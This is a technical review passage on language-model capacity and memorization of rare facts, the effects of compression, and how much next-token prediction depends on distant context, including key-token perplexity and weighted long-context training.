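Pan and colleagues trained small transformers on synthetic biographies of people whose frequencies followed a power law. As they made the models larger, loss fell first for the most common group of people and last for the rarest. A model with 7.2 million parameters never learned facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, however long it trained. When all people were equally common, loss stayed almost flat up to a critical model size, dropped sharply and then flattened again. The researchers explain that below this size, learning any one person helps no more than learning another, and that a larger model then learns some attributes of nearly everyone at once.

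Larger models do better on rare facts but still miss many. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) cites an experiment with 400,000 synthetic profiles in which a model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times. The paper argues that a model uses its capacity for common, structured patterns first and whatever remains for random facts.

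In models trained on natural text, the cutoff looks more gradual. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked automatically whether the references existed. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the 16 models of standard design, which ranged from 1 to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy rose smoothly with the logarithms of model size and of the number of publications on the topic, and these two quantities explained 60% of the variation.

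Smith and colleagues attribute the gradual rise to interference, in which a common fact leaves a stronger signal and a larger model has less background noise. But averaging over many references with different frequencies would also produce a gradual rise, even if each had a sharp cutoff. Their measure of frequency is also ambiguous, because a topic with more publications has more facts to learn as well as more mentions of each. The curve is good evidence that frequency and model size both matter, but we can infer little from it about the shape of the threshold for a single fact.

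### Rare sentences

Facts are convenient to test because each has one right answer, but an experimenter normally doesn't know the true probabilities of whole sentences. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got around this by using a trained language model as the source. They generated a million sentences from it, trained other models on them, and compared the probabilities those models assigned to 500,000 new sentences with the source model's exact probabilities.

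The models gave the new sentences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. The models also gave too much probability to scrambled, ill-formed strings. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

The overall underestimate is expected, because its average size is exactly the KL divergence. The larger error on rare sentences is more informative, though some of it may come from length, since long sentences are less probable and their errors add up over more tokens.

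The result is also weak evidence about what networks do when their capacity is limited. By about the fifth pass through the training sentences, one model matched the true probabilities of both the common and the rare ones, and the two errors vanished at nearly the same time. The model had enough capacity for the rare sentences it saw, but too few examples to predict those it didn't see.

### What compression removes

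Another approach is to reduce a trained network's capacity and see what disappears. *Pruning* deletes some of its connections or larger parts, and *quantization* makes its numbers less precise. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that compressed image classifiers could keep nearly the same overall accuracy while behaving very differently on a small subset of images. *As easy as PIE* (2025) reports the same for language models. Removing 20% to 50% of a network's connections barely changed average accuracy but lowered accuracy far more on the affected subset. The larger drop is partly a result of how researchers choose these examples, since they look for ones on which the compressed and original models disagree.

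Studies that sort the examples beforehand avoid this problem. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that medical image classifiers generally lost accuracy earlier on rare diseases than on common ones, and lost more of it, under every pruning method tested.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the internal signals of four language models to four bits. At the best settings, log-loss rose by only 0.08 to 0.21 bits per token, but the models answered 10% to 23% fewer factual questions correctly. To measure how widely known a fact was, the researchers counted how many of the other three models could answer the same question. The compressed models lost 43% to 51% of the answers that no other model knew, and typically 6% to 9% of those that all three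 knew. (For the model that knew the fewest answers, the figures were 43% and 19%.)

Average log-loss was a poor guide to how many correct answers a model lost. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the rounding error in one model with random noise of equal strength, log-loss changed by less than 0.02 bits per token, but the model lost 506 of its 777 original correct answers instead of 227.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 compressed models on 429 rare English words, asking each model to use a word in a sentence and, separately, to define it. At the most severe compression, models with under 2 billion parameters lost 20% to 67% of their definitions and usually far less of their ability to use the words in sentences. One model that had correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song no longer recognized the word, yet it wrote "We decided to take a dirge through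 Europe". Models above about 3 billion parameters mostly kept their definitions. Average log-loss was again a poor guide to what was lost, since two models whose log-loss rose by 0.53 and 0.56 bits per token lost 3.6% and 43.6% of their definitions, respectively.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrary result from applying 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The compressed models were still more accurate on popular facts than on rare ones, but their accuracy on popular facts had fallen by a larger fraction of its original value.

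Lucky guesses might explain this. Suppose a model correctly answers 50% of questions about popular facts and 20% of those about rare ones, and 10 percentage points of each score come from lucky guesses, which compression doesn't affect. If compression destroys half of the real knowledge in both groups, accuracy falls to 30% and 15%. The popular group keeps 60% of its original accuracy and the rare group keeps 75%, although both lost the same share of real knowledge. Even so, Wu and colleagues' result means we can't assume that compression removes rare facts first for every model and measure.

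Compression tests the knapsack prediction indirectly, because the prediction is about what a smaller network would have learned. Compressing a trained network disturbs it in many places at once and shows which knowledge is fragile.

### States that share a next-token prediction

A distinction between two contexts should be easiest to drop when it doesn't affect the next token, since merging the contexts adds no loss at that step. Shai and colleagues tested this in their 2024 paper on belief states, using a source that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is random whether the first was 0 or 1, so the first bit's value matters only for predicting the third.

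An observer of this source can hold 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The researchers trained a transformer on the source and looked for a linear map from its internal activity to the correct belief states. No single layer represented all the belief states, but the layers together did. Distances between the recovered states correlated strongly with distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) but only weakly with distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

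So the network distinguishes states that call for the same next-token prediction. The final layer mostly loses this distinction, which makes sense because its output concerns only the next token. A transformer also doesn't need to represent the belief states linearly to predict this source perfectly, since someone has built one by hand that doesn't.

The experiment is a weaker test than it may seem of whether networks drop distinctions that barely affect log-loss, because the pattern as a whole affects it a lot. A predictor that ignored the pattern would lose a full bit on every third token, or 0.33 bits per token, which is very large by the standards of natural text. Some of the individual states matter much less. An observer that has found its place in the cycle uses only five of the 36 states, so the other 31 become rare later in a passage, yet the network represents them too.

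Later work by the same group found networks dropping distinctions that were not rare. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five small processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into one stream of tokens. Tracking the processes jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. If the processes are independent, tracking them separately loses nothing, and the transformers ended up using roughly ten dimensions.

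The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so its beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking the processes separately makes predictions worse. At every noise level, the networks still collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed at about ten when the noise was low, but at high noise they slowly added dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy.

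Larger networks, with 480 dimensions available, behaved much the same way, so lack of room can't explain the early omission. It may still fit an ordering by loss saved per dimension, because the first ten dimensions probably save far more than any of the next 232. But the order also depends on what training finds easily, which the knapsack argument leaves out. (The experiment doesn't test delayed distinctions. In these sources, different beliefs about a process always give different predictions for its next output.)

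*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the finding to transformers trained on two agents that respond to each other, and finds separate representations of the two agents' beliefs. There is little evidence so far from ordinary language models. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched large pretrained models for similar structure, and only one candidate was supported both by its predictions and by experiments that altered the network's activity.

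### One mechanism for many contexts

Much of the conflict disappears if we price mechanisms instead of contexts. A neural network doesn't have a separate entry for each context. It has mechanisms that each affect predictions in many contexts, and it can't drop one context from a mechanism without extra machinery to make the exception. For a mechanism that takes B bits, the quantity to compare with the threshold is

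loss saved per bit = Σ f(c) · d(c) / B,

where the sum runs over every context c that the mechanism helps with, f(c) is the frequency of c, and d(c) is the extra loss there without the mechanism. For an isolated fact, the sum has a single term with d = B, so the formula gives the fact's own frequency, as before.

Addition shows how much a shared rule helps. There are a million ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 999. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to such a sum, all sums are equally common, and a model that can't add loses about 10 bits on each answer. A particular sum then comes up once in 100 billion tokens. If the model stored each answer separately, using 10 bits for each, every bit of capacity would reduce the loss by 10⁻¹¹ bits per token. A general rule that took 10,000 bits would reduce the loss by 10⁻⁴ bits per token, or 10⁻⁸ per bit of capacity, which is a thousand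 times as much. That ratio is the size of a table of all the answers (10 million bits) divided by the size of the rule. Once the model has the rule, it needs no more capacity for rare sums, even those that never occurred in training.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence for this difference. *Grokking* occurs when a network that has memorized its training examples later begins to answer new ones correctly. Varma and colleagues explain it as competition between a mechanism that memorizes and one that generalizes. They compare the two by how large the network's parameters must be to produce a confident answer. Memorizing requires larger parameters with every added example, while a general rule requires the same size however many examples it covers. Above a critical number of examples, the rule needs smaller parameters than memorizing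 does, and weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, gradually shifts the network toward the rule.

This explanation predicts that a network that has learned the rule will go back to memorizing if it is trained further on too few examples. Experiments confirmed this, and the network then failed on new examples. Every remaining training example still obeyed the rule, but there were too few of them to make the rule more efficient than memorizing.

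A model can also fail to learn a rule when examples of it fall below a threshold frequency. Gu and colleagues replaced the pages mentioning "slope" in a mathematical text collection with worked examples of finding the slope between two random points. About 99 million different questions were possible, so a model would seldom see the same one twice. Accuracy still jumped at a certain model size and at a certain share of mathematical text, much as it had for biographies. The jumps depended on how often slope questions appeared as a whole.

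The same reasoning explains the 36 belief states. One updating rule produces all of them, and the network needs that rule at nearly every token. Keeping a rare belief state separate takes little or no extra capacity, whereas merging it with another might take an extra mechanism. Similarly, in the five-process experiment, five small trackers cover every combination of hidden states, including rare ones. Representing correlations between the processes takes many more dimensions, and the networks left out these correlations at first.

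### Which rare structure should survive

A network should still handle rare cases when they follow from mechanisms that common cases already require. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) gives the example of English phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" precedes a plural, though it normally can't. Models learned this construction even when researchers had removed every instance of it from the training text. Related, more common constructions helped them learn it.

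Isolated facts have no such support and should disappear once their frequency falls below the threshold. The compressed model that could write "dirge" but not define it fits this pattern. Putting a noun into a sentence uses grammar that the model needs constantly, while the meaning of a rare word is useful almost nowhere else. Better training methods may widen this difference between skills and facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* argues that such methods can fit reasoning and language skills into fewer parameters but can't store a random fact in fewer bits than it contains.

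Networks may also drop exceptions to common rules. Years divisible by four are leap years, but a century year must be divisible by 400. A model could apply the main rule correctly to a year it had never seen and still get 1900 wrong, because the exception requires an extra mechanism that helps with very few dates. Some kinds of memory also help only rarely. In chess, tracking the pieces' positions helps to predict every move, but remembering whether a king has moved helps only with castling. The taxi networks fit this pattern, since a full map is useful at almost every turn of a random walk but not of a shortest route.

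Explaining a rare distinction's survival by saying it shares a mechanism with something common is circular if the survival is the only evidence of sharing. To avoid this, an experimenter has to vary the sharing directly. One could plant isolated facts and instances of a new rule in a training text, all equally rare, and then add different instances of the rule without making any instance more common. If networks store mechanisms, accuracy on the original instances should rise as others are added, while accuracy on the isolated facts should not change.

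## How much text prediction depends on distant context

Remembering distant text uses capacity, so by the knapsack argument a network should do it only if it reduces log-loss enough over the whole text. The short-memory theorem limits that reduction when the information E shared by a source's past and future is finite. E may be infinite for natural text, so researchers have tried to measure how much a longer context window improves prediction.

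### Hilberg's hypothesis

Claude Shannon estimated how uncertain the next letter of printed English is, given the letters before it. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) describes how the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted these estimates on log-log axes in 1990. The dozen or so points lay close to a straight line, and Hilberg conjectured that the total entropy of a block of n letters grows roughly in proportion to √n.

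Taken literally, the hypothesis gives English an entropy rate of zero, because √n divided by n approaches zero as n grows. A reader with enough earlier text could then predict almost every letter. Most researchers think the entropy rate is positive, although *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) treats the question as open. They usually work with a relaxed version of the hypothesis, which allows any entropy rate and requires only that the information shared by two neighboring blocks of length n grow as a power n^β.

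The relaxed hypothesis follows if the excess log-loss of the best window predictor, h_n − h, falls slowly enough, for example as n^(−γ) with γ between 0 and 1. The sum of these gaps over all n is E. Their running total grows as n^(1−γ), so β = 1 − γ and E is infinite. A longer window then always reduces log-loss, but each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining excess, so the reductions get smaller.

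For a long time there was little evidence for the square-root growth. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* describes it as roughly verified only for blocks of up to 50 letters. Compression programs can handle far longer texts, but a program that learns slowly can make the growth look like a power law when it isn't. According to *Hilberg Exponents* (2014), estimates from Lempel–Ziv compression grow roughly as a power law even for sources with a fixed number of parameters, where the true growth is only logarithmic. A better code did distinguish such sources from natural language.

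In *L2M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) instead used a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B. They measured its loss on the second half of a passage with and without the first half as context, and took the difference as an estimate of the information the halves share. As a check, they also compared the loss given the real first half with the loss given one from another passage. By both methods, the shared information in old books and Wikipedia articles grew as a power of length over thousands of tokens. They think both methods underestimate the exponent, β. The growth seems to continue well past the length of a paragraph, though no finite measurement can show that it never stops.

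### How quickly the excess falls

Cagnetta and colleagues measured the decay on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained networks on increasing amounts of each and recorded the loss separately for predictions based on one earlier token, two earlier tokens, and so on. A trained network's loss given n tokens can't be lower than the true uncertainty, and for small n the curves converged as the training data grew. Several kinds of network gave nearly the same curve, so its shape appears to be a property of the text. The fitted γ was 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText.

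With an exponent of 0.265, doubling the window removes about 17% of the excess, and halving the excess takes a window about 14 times as long. If a 100-token window left an excess of 1 bit per token, extending it to 200 tokens would save 0.17 bits per token. The tenth doubling, from 51,200 to 102,400 tokens, would save only 0.03 bits per token.

These figures use the measured decay of the loss as the decay of the excess. But Cagnetta and colleagues fitted a power law to the loss and rescaled their curves by multiplying the whole loss by n^γ, with no separate term for the entropy rate. This works well if the entropy rate is small compared with the loss in the range they studied. If half the loss at some window were unavoidable, the exponent for the excess there would be twice the fitted one, and doubling the window would remove about 31% of the excess. Uncertainty about the entropy rate of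 English therefore makes it uncertain how much a longer window can help.

### Why more data makes a longer window usable

A predictor can use a distant token only if it can learn from its training text what that token predicts. Cagnetta and colleagues build on this to develop a theory of how loss falls with data. For every pair of tokens, they compare how often the two occur n places apart with how often they would by chance. They measure the signal at distance n by the largest singular value of the resulting table, which is the strength of its strongest pattern. The signal fell as n^(−κ), with κ about 0.88 for TinyStories and 0.94 for WikiText.

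Counts from a text of P tokens contain random noise proportional to 1/√P. Correlations at distance n stand out only when n^(−κ) is larger than this noise, so the longest usable distance is

n* ∝ P^(1/(2κ)).

If a network quickly learns to use everything within n*, its remaining excess comes mainly from text further back. That excess is proportional to (n*)^(−γ), which gives

excess log-loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2κ)).

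| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-decay exponent, γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Correlation exponent, κ | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Data needed to double the usable window | 3.4 times as much | 3.7 times as much |
| Predicted exponent for loss against data | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Excess removed by doubling the data | 12% | 9% |

The predictions agreed with the trained networks' learning curves, although the researchers had not fitted the predicted exponents to those curves. When they rescaled the loss by n^γ and the amount of data by n^(2κ), the curves for different n fell roughly onto a single curve. They also tested the assumption that networks quickly learn to use the context within reach, and it held for the windows they checked, which were up to 12 tokens long.

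In *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025), Shi, Ma and colleagues trained small networks with various context lengths on 200 million to 750 million tokens of web text. For each amount of training text, predictions of new text got worse once the context exceeded a certain length, and that length increased with the amount of training text. More context never makes an ideal predictor worse, but it can hurt a trained network because the network has to learn from limited data which of the additional tokens to ignore.

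The theory is weakest at long range. In Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments, the usable window reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models accept hundreds of thousands. The correlations in WikiText also decay differently beyond about 32 tokens, and the fit excludes those distances. Pair counts may also be a poor guide to what a network can learn at longer distances. Evidence for a general rule such as "names that have appeared tend to appear again" comes from thousands of different names, so a network might learn the rule long before the counts for any one pair of tokens rise above the noise.

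The predicted data exponents are close to 0.2, the value a Zipf tail gives for a = 1.25. We therefore can't tell from a slow fall in loss whether a model mostly lacks rare facts or mostly fails to use distant text.

### How often a prediction needs distant text

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), Khandelwal, He and colleagues hid all but the most recent words from an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network that was then standard. About 200 words were enough to bring perplexity within about 1% of its value with the full text. A 1% difference in perplexity is 0.014 bits per word, so the more distant words helped only slightly on average. This average doesn't show whether they helped every prediction slightly or a few predictions a lot.

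Within those 200 words, shuffling the words more than 50 places back made almost no difference to the network's predictions, but replacing them with random text did, so the network seems to have kept only a rough record of the topic of distant text. The network needed more than 200 words of context to predict words that occurred fewer than 800 times in the training text, about 50 to predict common words, and about ten to predict words like "the".

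Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much recent text three transformers with 7 or 8 billion parameters needed to predict the next token. They defined the *minimal context length* of a prediction as the smallest number of recent tokens the model needs for its top guess to be correct and at least 0.2 more probable than its second guess. They started with the last 32 tokens and added more in steps. In government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of up to 7,000 tokens, 75% to 80% of the predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens.

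That share applies only to cases in which the model, given the full text, was right and confident. This selection sensibly removes tokens that nobody could predict, but it also removes tokens that a better model could determine from distant text, and tokens for which distant text only shifts the odds. We can't tell from these cases what the share would be for all tokens.

The definition also leaves out gains that don't change the top guess. If the right token has probability 0.6 with 32 tokens in view and 0.9 with the full text, the prediction counts as needing only 32 tokens, even though the rest of the text reduces the log-loss by 0.58 bits.

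A second measure avoids both problems. It finds how much recent text is enough to bring the whole next-token distribution close to the one with full context, whatever token comes next. Distance is measured as the square root of the equal-weight Jensen–Shannon divergence, the same divergence that gives the log-loss added by a merge. With a limit of 0.2, most predictions still needed little context, though the pattern was less extreme. With a limit of 0.1, which allows only a quarter of the divergence, the required lengths were spread much more evenly. Some distributions, mainly for the shorter passages, were U-shaped, with many predictions needing either very little of the text or nearly all of it. This suggests that distant text often adjusts the probabilities, even though it rarely changes the best guess.

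*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) also finds widespread effects. Doubling a context that was already thousands of tokens long lowered the loss on more than 40% of tokens in almost all cases, and the loss always fell on more tokens than it rose on. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any change to the context slightly alters nearly every probability, and random changes would lower the loss on about half of all tokens, so the size of the gains matters more than the number of tokens that improve.

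*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares a strong model's prediction of each token given the full text with its prediction given a shortened context. In government reports, the full text made fewer than 10% of tokens more than 7.4 times as probable (a gain of 2 nats).

In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used roughly the last 4,000 tokens as the short context and also required the model to predict the token fairly well with the full text. If 1% of a text's tokens met that requirement and gained at least 2 nats (2.9 bits) from the distant text, losing that text would add at least about 0.03 bits per token to the average loss. A model could make up for that with better predictions on other tokens and still be useless for finding a clause on page one of a contract.

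### How much a model has to carry forward

If the information shared by the two halves of a text keeps growing as the text gets longer, a model needs an ever larger memory to capture all of it. Chen and colleagues call this the *L2M condition*. They define a model's history state as everything it keeps from earlier tokens to predict later ones. In a recurrent network, this is the running state. In a transformer, it is the set of internal values stored for every earlier token and used at each step.

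The proof is short. Everything the model uses from the first half of a text must pass through the history state z and the current token. The information its predictions share with the first half therefore can't exceed what these two can hold:

shared information ≤ C · (size of z) + log(size of vocabulary),

where C is a constant that depends on how precisely the model stores each number. Since the left side has to grow as L^β for a text of length L, the size of z must grow at least that fast. A transformer meets the condition automatically, because its history state grows in proportion to L. A recurrent network of fixed size fails it once texts become long enough.

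A model can fail the condition without having a much higher average log-loss. Forgetting the first half of a text raises the best possible total loss on the second half by at most the information the two halves share. With β = 0.75, a text 16 times as long has 8 times as much shared information but 16 times as many tokens, so the largest possible increase per token falls by half. As texts get longer, a model with a fixed memory loses more information about them in total, but its average loss gets closer to the best possible. This is the same conclusion as the short-memory theorem's, but for a source with infinite E.

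Chen and colleagues tested the idea by comparing GPT-2 transformers with Mamba networks, which store earlier context in a state of fixed size. On artificial sources whose shared information grows as a power of length, GPT-2 predicted about equally well at every length up to 4,096, while Mamba networks had to be much larger to do as well at the longest lengths. On 4,096-token passages from old books, a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 130-million-parameter Mamba predicted equally well at first, but GPT-2 predicted better later in the passage. A 790-million-parameter Mamba predicted better than a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 at the start, but no better by the end.

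The results on books fit the theory in direction, but the bound is very unlikely to explain them. Half of a 4,096-token passage contains at most about 32,000 bits. A state of 2,000 16-bit numbers could hold that much, and Mamba networks of this size have far larger states. The difficulty probably lies in learning what to store in a fixed-size state before the later text shows what will be needed. A transformer can look back at the earlier text, so it can make that selection later.

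### Scoring only the tokens that need distance

If so few tokens depend strongly on distant text, average loss should be a poor measure of how well a model uses it. In *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, Sun and Hsieh (2024) compared more than 40 versions of one transformer that differed only in a setting that controls how attention weakens with distance. Versions with the same loss on the last part of long book passages differed greatly in how often they could retrieve a planted fact. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) similarly reports that neither loss in ordinary pretraining nor loss during training on long texts correlates well with performance on long-context tasks.

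Fang and colleagues therefore average the loss only over key tokens. A token is key if a strong reference model, given the full text, assigns it a probability that is above 0.135 and more than 7.4 times what it assigns given only the last 4,096 tokens. The 0.135 threshold removes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the full text. On an artificial lookup task with known answers, the two conditions together identified the answer tokens with 98.2% accuracy.

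They then calculated ordinary perplexity and key-token perplexity for a range of models on 50 government reports, and compared both with the models' scores on three sets of long-context tasks. Lower perplexity is better, so a useful measure should have a correlation near −1 with those scores.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on all tokens | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
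| Perplexity on key tokens | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

On two of the three, models with *worse* ordinary perplexity tended to do slightly better. The problem is the choice of tokens rather than log-loss itself, which works well when computed on the right ones.

Key-token perplexity still depends on the reference model. The score omits any use of distant context that the reference model misses, and the method stopped working when Fang and colleagues let each model choose its own key tokens. The method also needs texts with enough key tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excludes examples with fewer than ten because their scores sometimes become extremely large.

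### Training with unequal weights

Fang and colleagues give these tokens more weight in training by multiplying each token's loss by the ratio of its probability given the full text to its probability given a short context, up to a maximum of 5. The model being trained computes both probabilities. They tested this while extending Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, to texts of 32,000 tokens, using two training datasets and two methods of extending the context window.

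Calculating the second probability adds about 80% to the compute needed for each training step, so 100 weighted steps take about as much compute as 180 ordinary ones. Averaging over the three setups allows a fairer comparison.

| | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, 200 steps | 25.4 | 21.3 | 43.4 |
| Unequal weights, 100 steps | 25.4 | 36.0 | 45.8 |
| Unequal weights, 200 steps | 26.3 | 34.7 | 48.2 |

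At roughly equal cost, the gain is large on LongEval, which asks the model to look up one line among more than a thousand. It is small on RULER, which is mostly artificial retrieval and tracking, and zero on LongBench, which consists largely of questions and summaries based on real documents. (Fang and colleagues could later reduce the extra cost to 36%, which would make the comparison more favorable.)

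*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) studies a wider range of weights. It scores each token by the absolute difference between its log-loss under a long-context model and under a short-context model. One example is a passage of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* in which the character Melquíades returns after 10,000 tokens. The loss on the first piece of his name is 4.84 for a model with a context of 8,000 tokens and 3.76 for one with 32,000, so that piece gets a high weight. The last piece, "ades", is easy for both models and gets almost no weight.

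One study extended Llama-3 8B's context window from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by training it on old books. Some runs trained only on the highest-scoring tokens, while others mixed graded token weights with equal ones. The short-context scorer was either the original model or the model in training, given only part of the context. The study used MMLU, a set of exam questions, to test whether the model could still handle short texts.

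| Training | MMLU | LongBench | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after stretching the context | 62.3 | 38.2 | 77.9 |
| Equal weights | 63.4 | 44.4 | 89.9 |
| Top 20% of tokens, scored by the model in training | 60.2 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Top 40% of tokens, scored by the original model | 63.7 | 45.1 | 90.4 |
| Graded weights, scored by the model in training | 62.9 | 45.1 | 90.1 |
| Graded weights, scored by the original model | 63.1 | 43.9 | 90.3 |

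The run with the largest gain on real documents also had the largest decline on short texts. It ignored the first 8,000 tokens of every text because the long and short views are identical there, so all the scores are zero. Using the original model as the scorer avoided this decline but kept only about a third of the gain on LongBench.

Training with equal weights raised the RULER score by 12 points, and the best weighting added about half a point more. On LongBench, equal weights added 6 points and the best weighting another 2. If equal weighting were the main reason models fail to use distant text, we would expect the best weighting to add more points than training with equal weights did.

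One of Helm and colleagues' variants scored only tokens that the long-context model predicted better than the short-context one. It did worse than weighting all tokens equally on all three tests, with 85.3 on RULER. They explain that loss falls slightly for most tokens as a text goes on, so this rule selects many uninformative tokens and leaves out tokens that the model still has to learn to predict from nearby text.

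### Weights that distort the predictions

Unequal weights can also change which predictions are best. If a weight depends only on the context, the true probabilities still minimize the weighted loss, and the weights only change the frequencies f(c) in the excess log-loss formula. But the weights used by Fang and colleagues and by Helm and colleagues depend on which token came next. For fixed weights w(x), the prediction that minimizes −Σ p(x) w(x) log q(x) is proportional to p(x)w(x), so it differs from p unless all possible tokens have equal weight.

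Suppose a character's name comes next one time in five in some context, and the loss gives the name a weight of 5 and everything else a weight of 1. The best prediction under this weighted loss gives the name a probability of 0.56 instead of 0.2, which raises ordinary log-loss by an average of 0.38 bits whenever the context occurs. The model would use the name far too often. Brief training may not shift the probability that far, and Fang and colleagues found no harm on tasks of normal length. Still, Helm and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are preferable with unlimited data, because only equal weights make the true distribution the target.

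Vakilian and colleagues' method, TaBoo, adjusts a trained model's output without retraining it. It compares the model's prediction from the full text with its prediction from only the last 32 tokens. If the two differ substantially, it boosts every token whose probability is at least 0.05 higher with the full text. On questions about stories, this raised LLaMA-3-8B's average answer score from 24.0 to 32.0. Since TaBoo only amplifies the distant text's existing effect on the prediction, the model must already have been using that text to some extent.

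Part of the improvement may come from making the model's sampling less random. Vakilian and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, and the best answer's score usually improved less than the average score. For Qwen2-7B on questions that combine several passages, the average score rose from 59.4 to 63.2, while the best answer's score fell from 80.5 to 79.2.

### Whether equal weighting causes the omissions

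When every token counts equally in the average loss, training puts little pressure on a model to learn long-range distinctions early. If one token in a hundred depends strongly on text thousands of tokens back, such tokens make up only 1% of the terms in the average. Giving them more weight helps the model learn some of these distinctions faster, especially those that require looking up an exact string.

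But a model can also learn them when the loss weights all tokens equally, if it trains on enough long text. Qiao and colleagues used the usual loss to train models with 109 combinations of model size, amount of ordinary training and amount of further training on 32,000-token texts. Key-token loss kept falling with more long-text training, and a sum of power laws in model size and the two amounts of data fitted the results well. A fit to models with up to 245 million parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary) predicted the key-token loss of a model more than three times as large with an average error below 2%.

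They also trained that larger model for longer, on about 100 billion tokens of long text. Its retrieval scores were still improving at the end, and the benefit remained after they extended the context to 128,000 tokens and trained the model to follow instructions. The fitted curve can't hold indefinitely, because it eventually predicts a negative loss. But within the range they tested, the model's failures on distant text depended heavily on how much long text it had trained on, even though every token counted equally in the loss.
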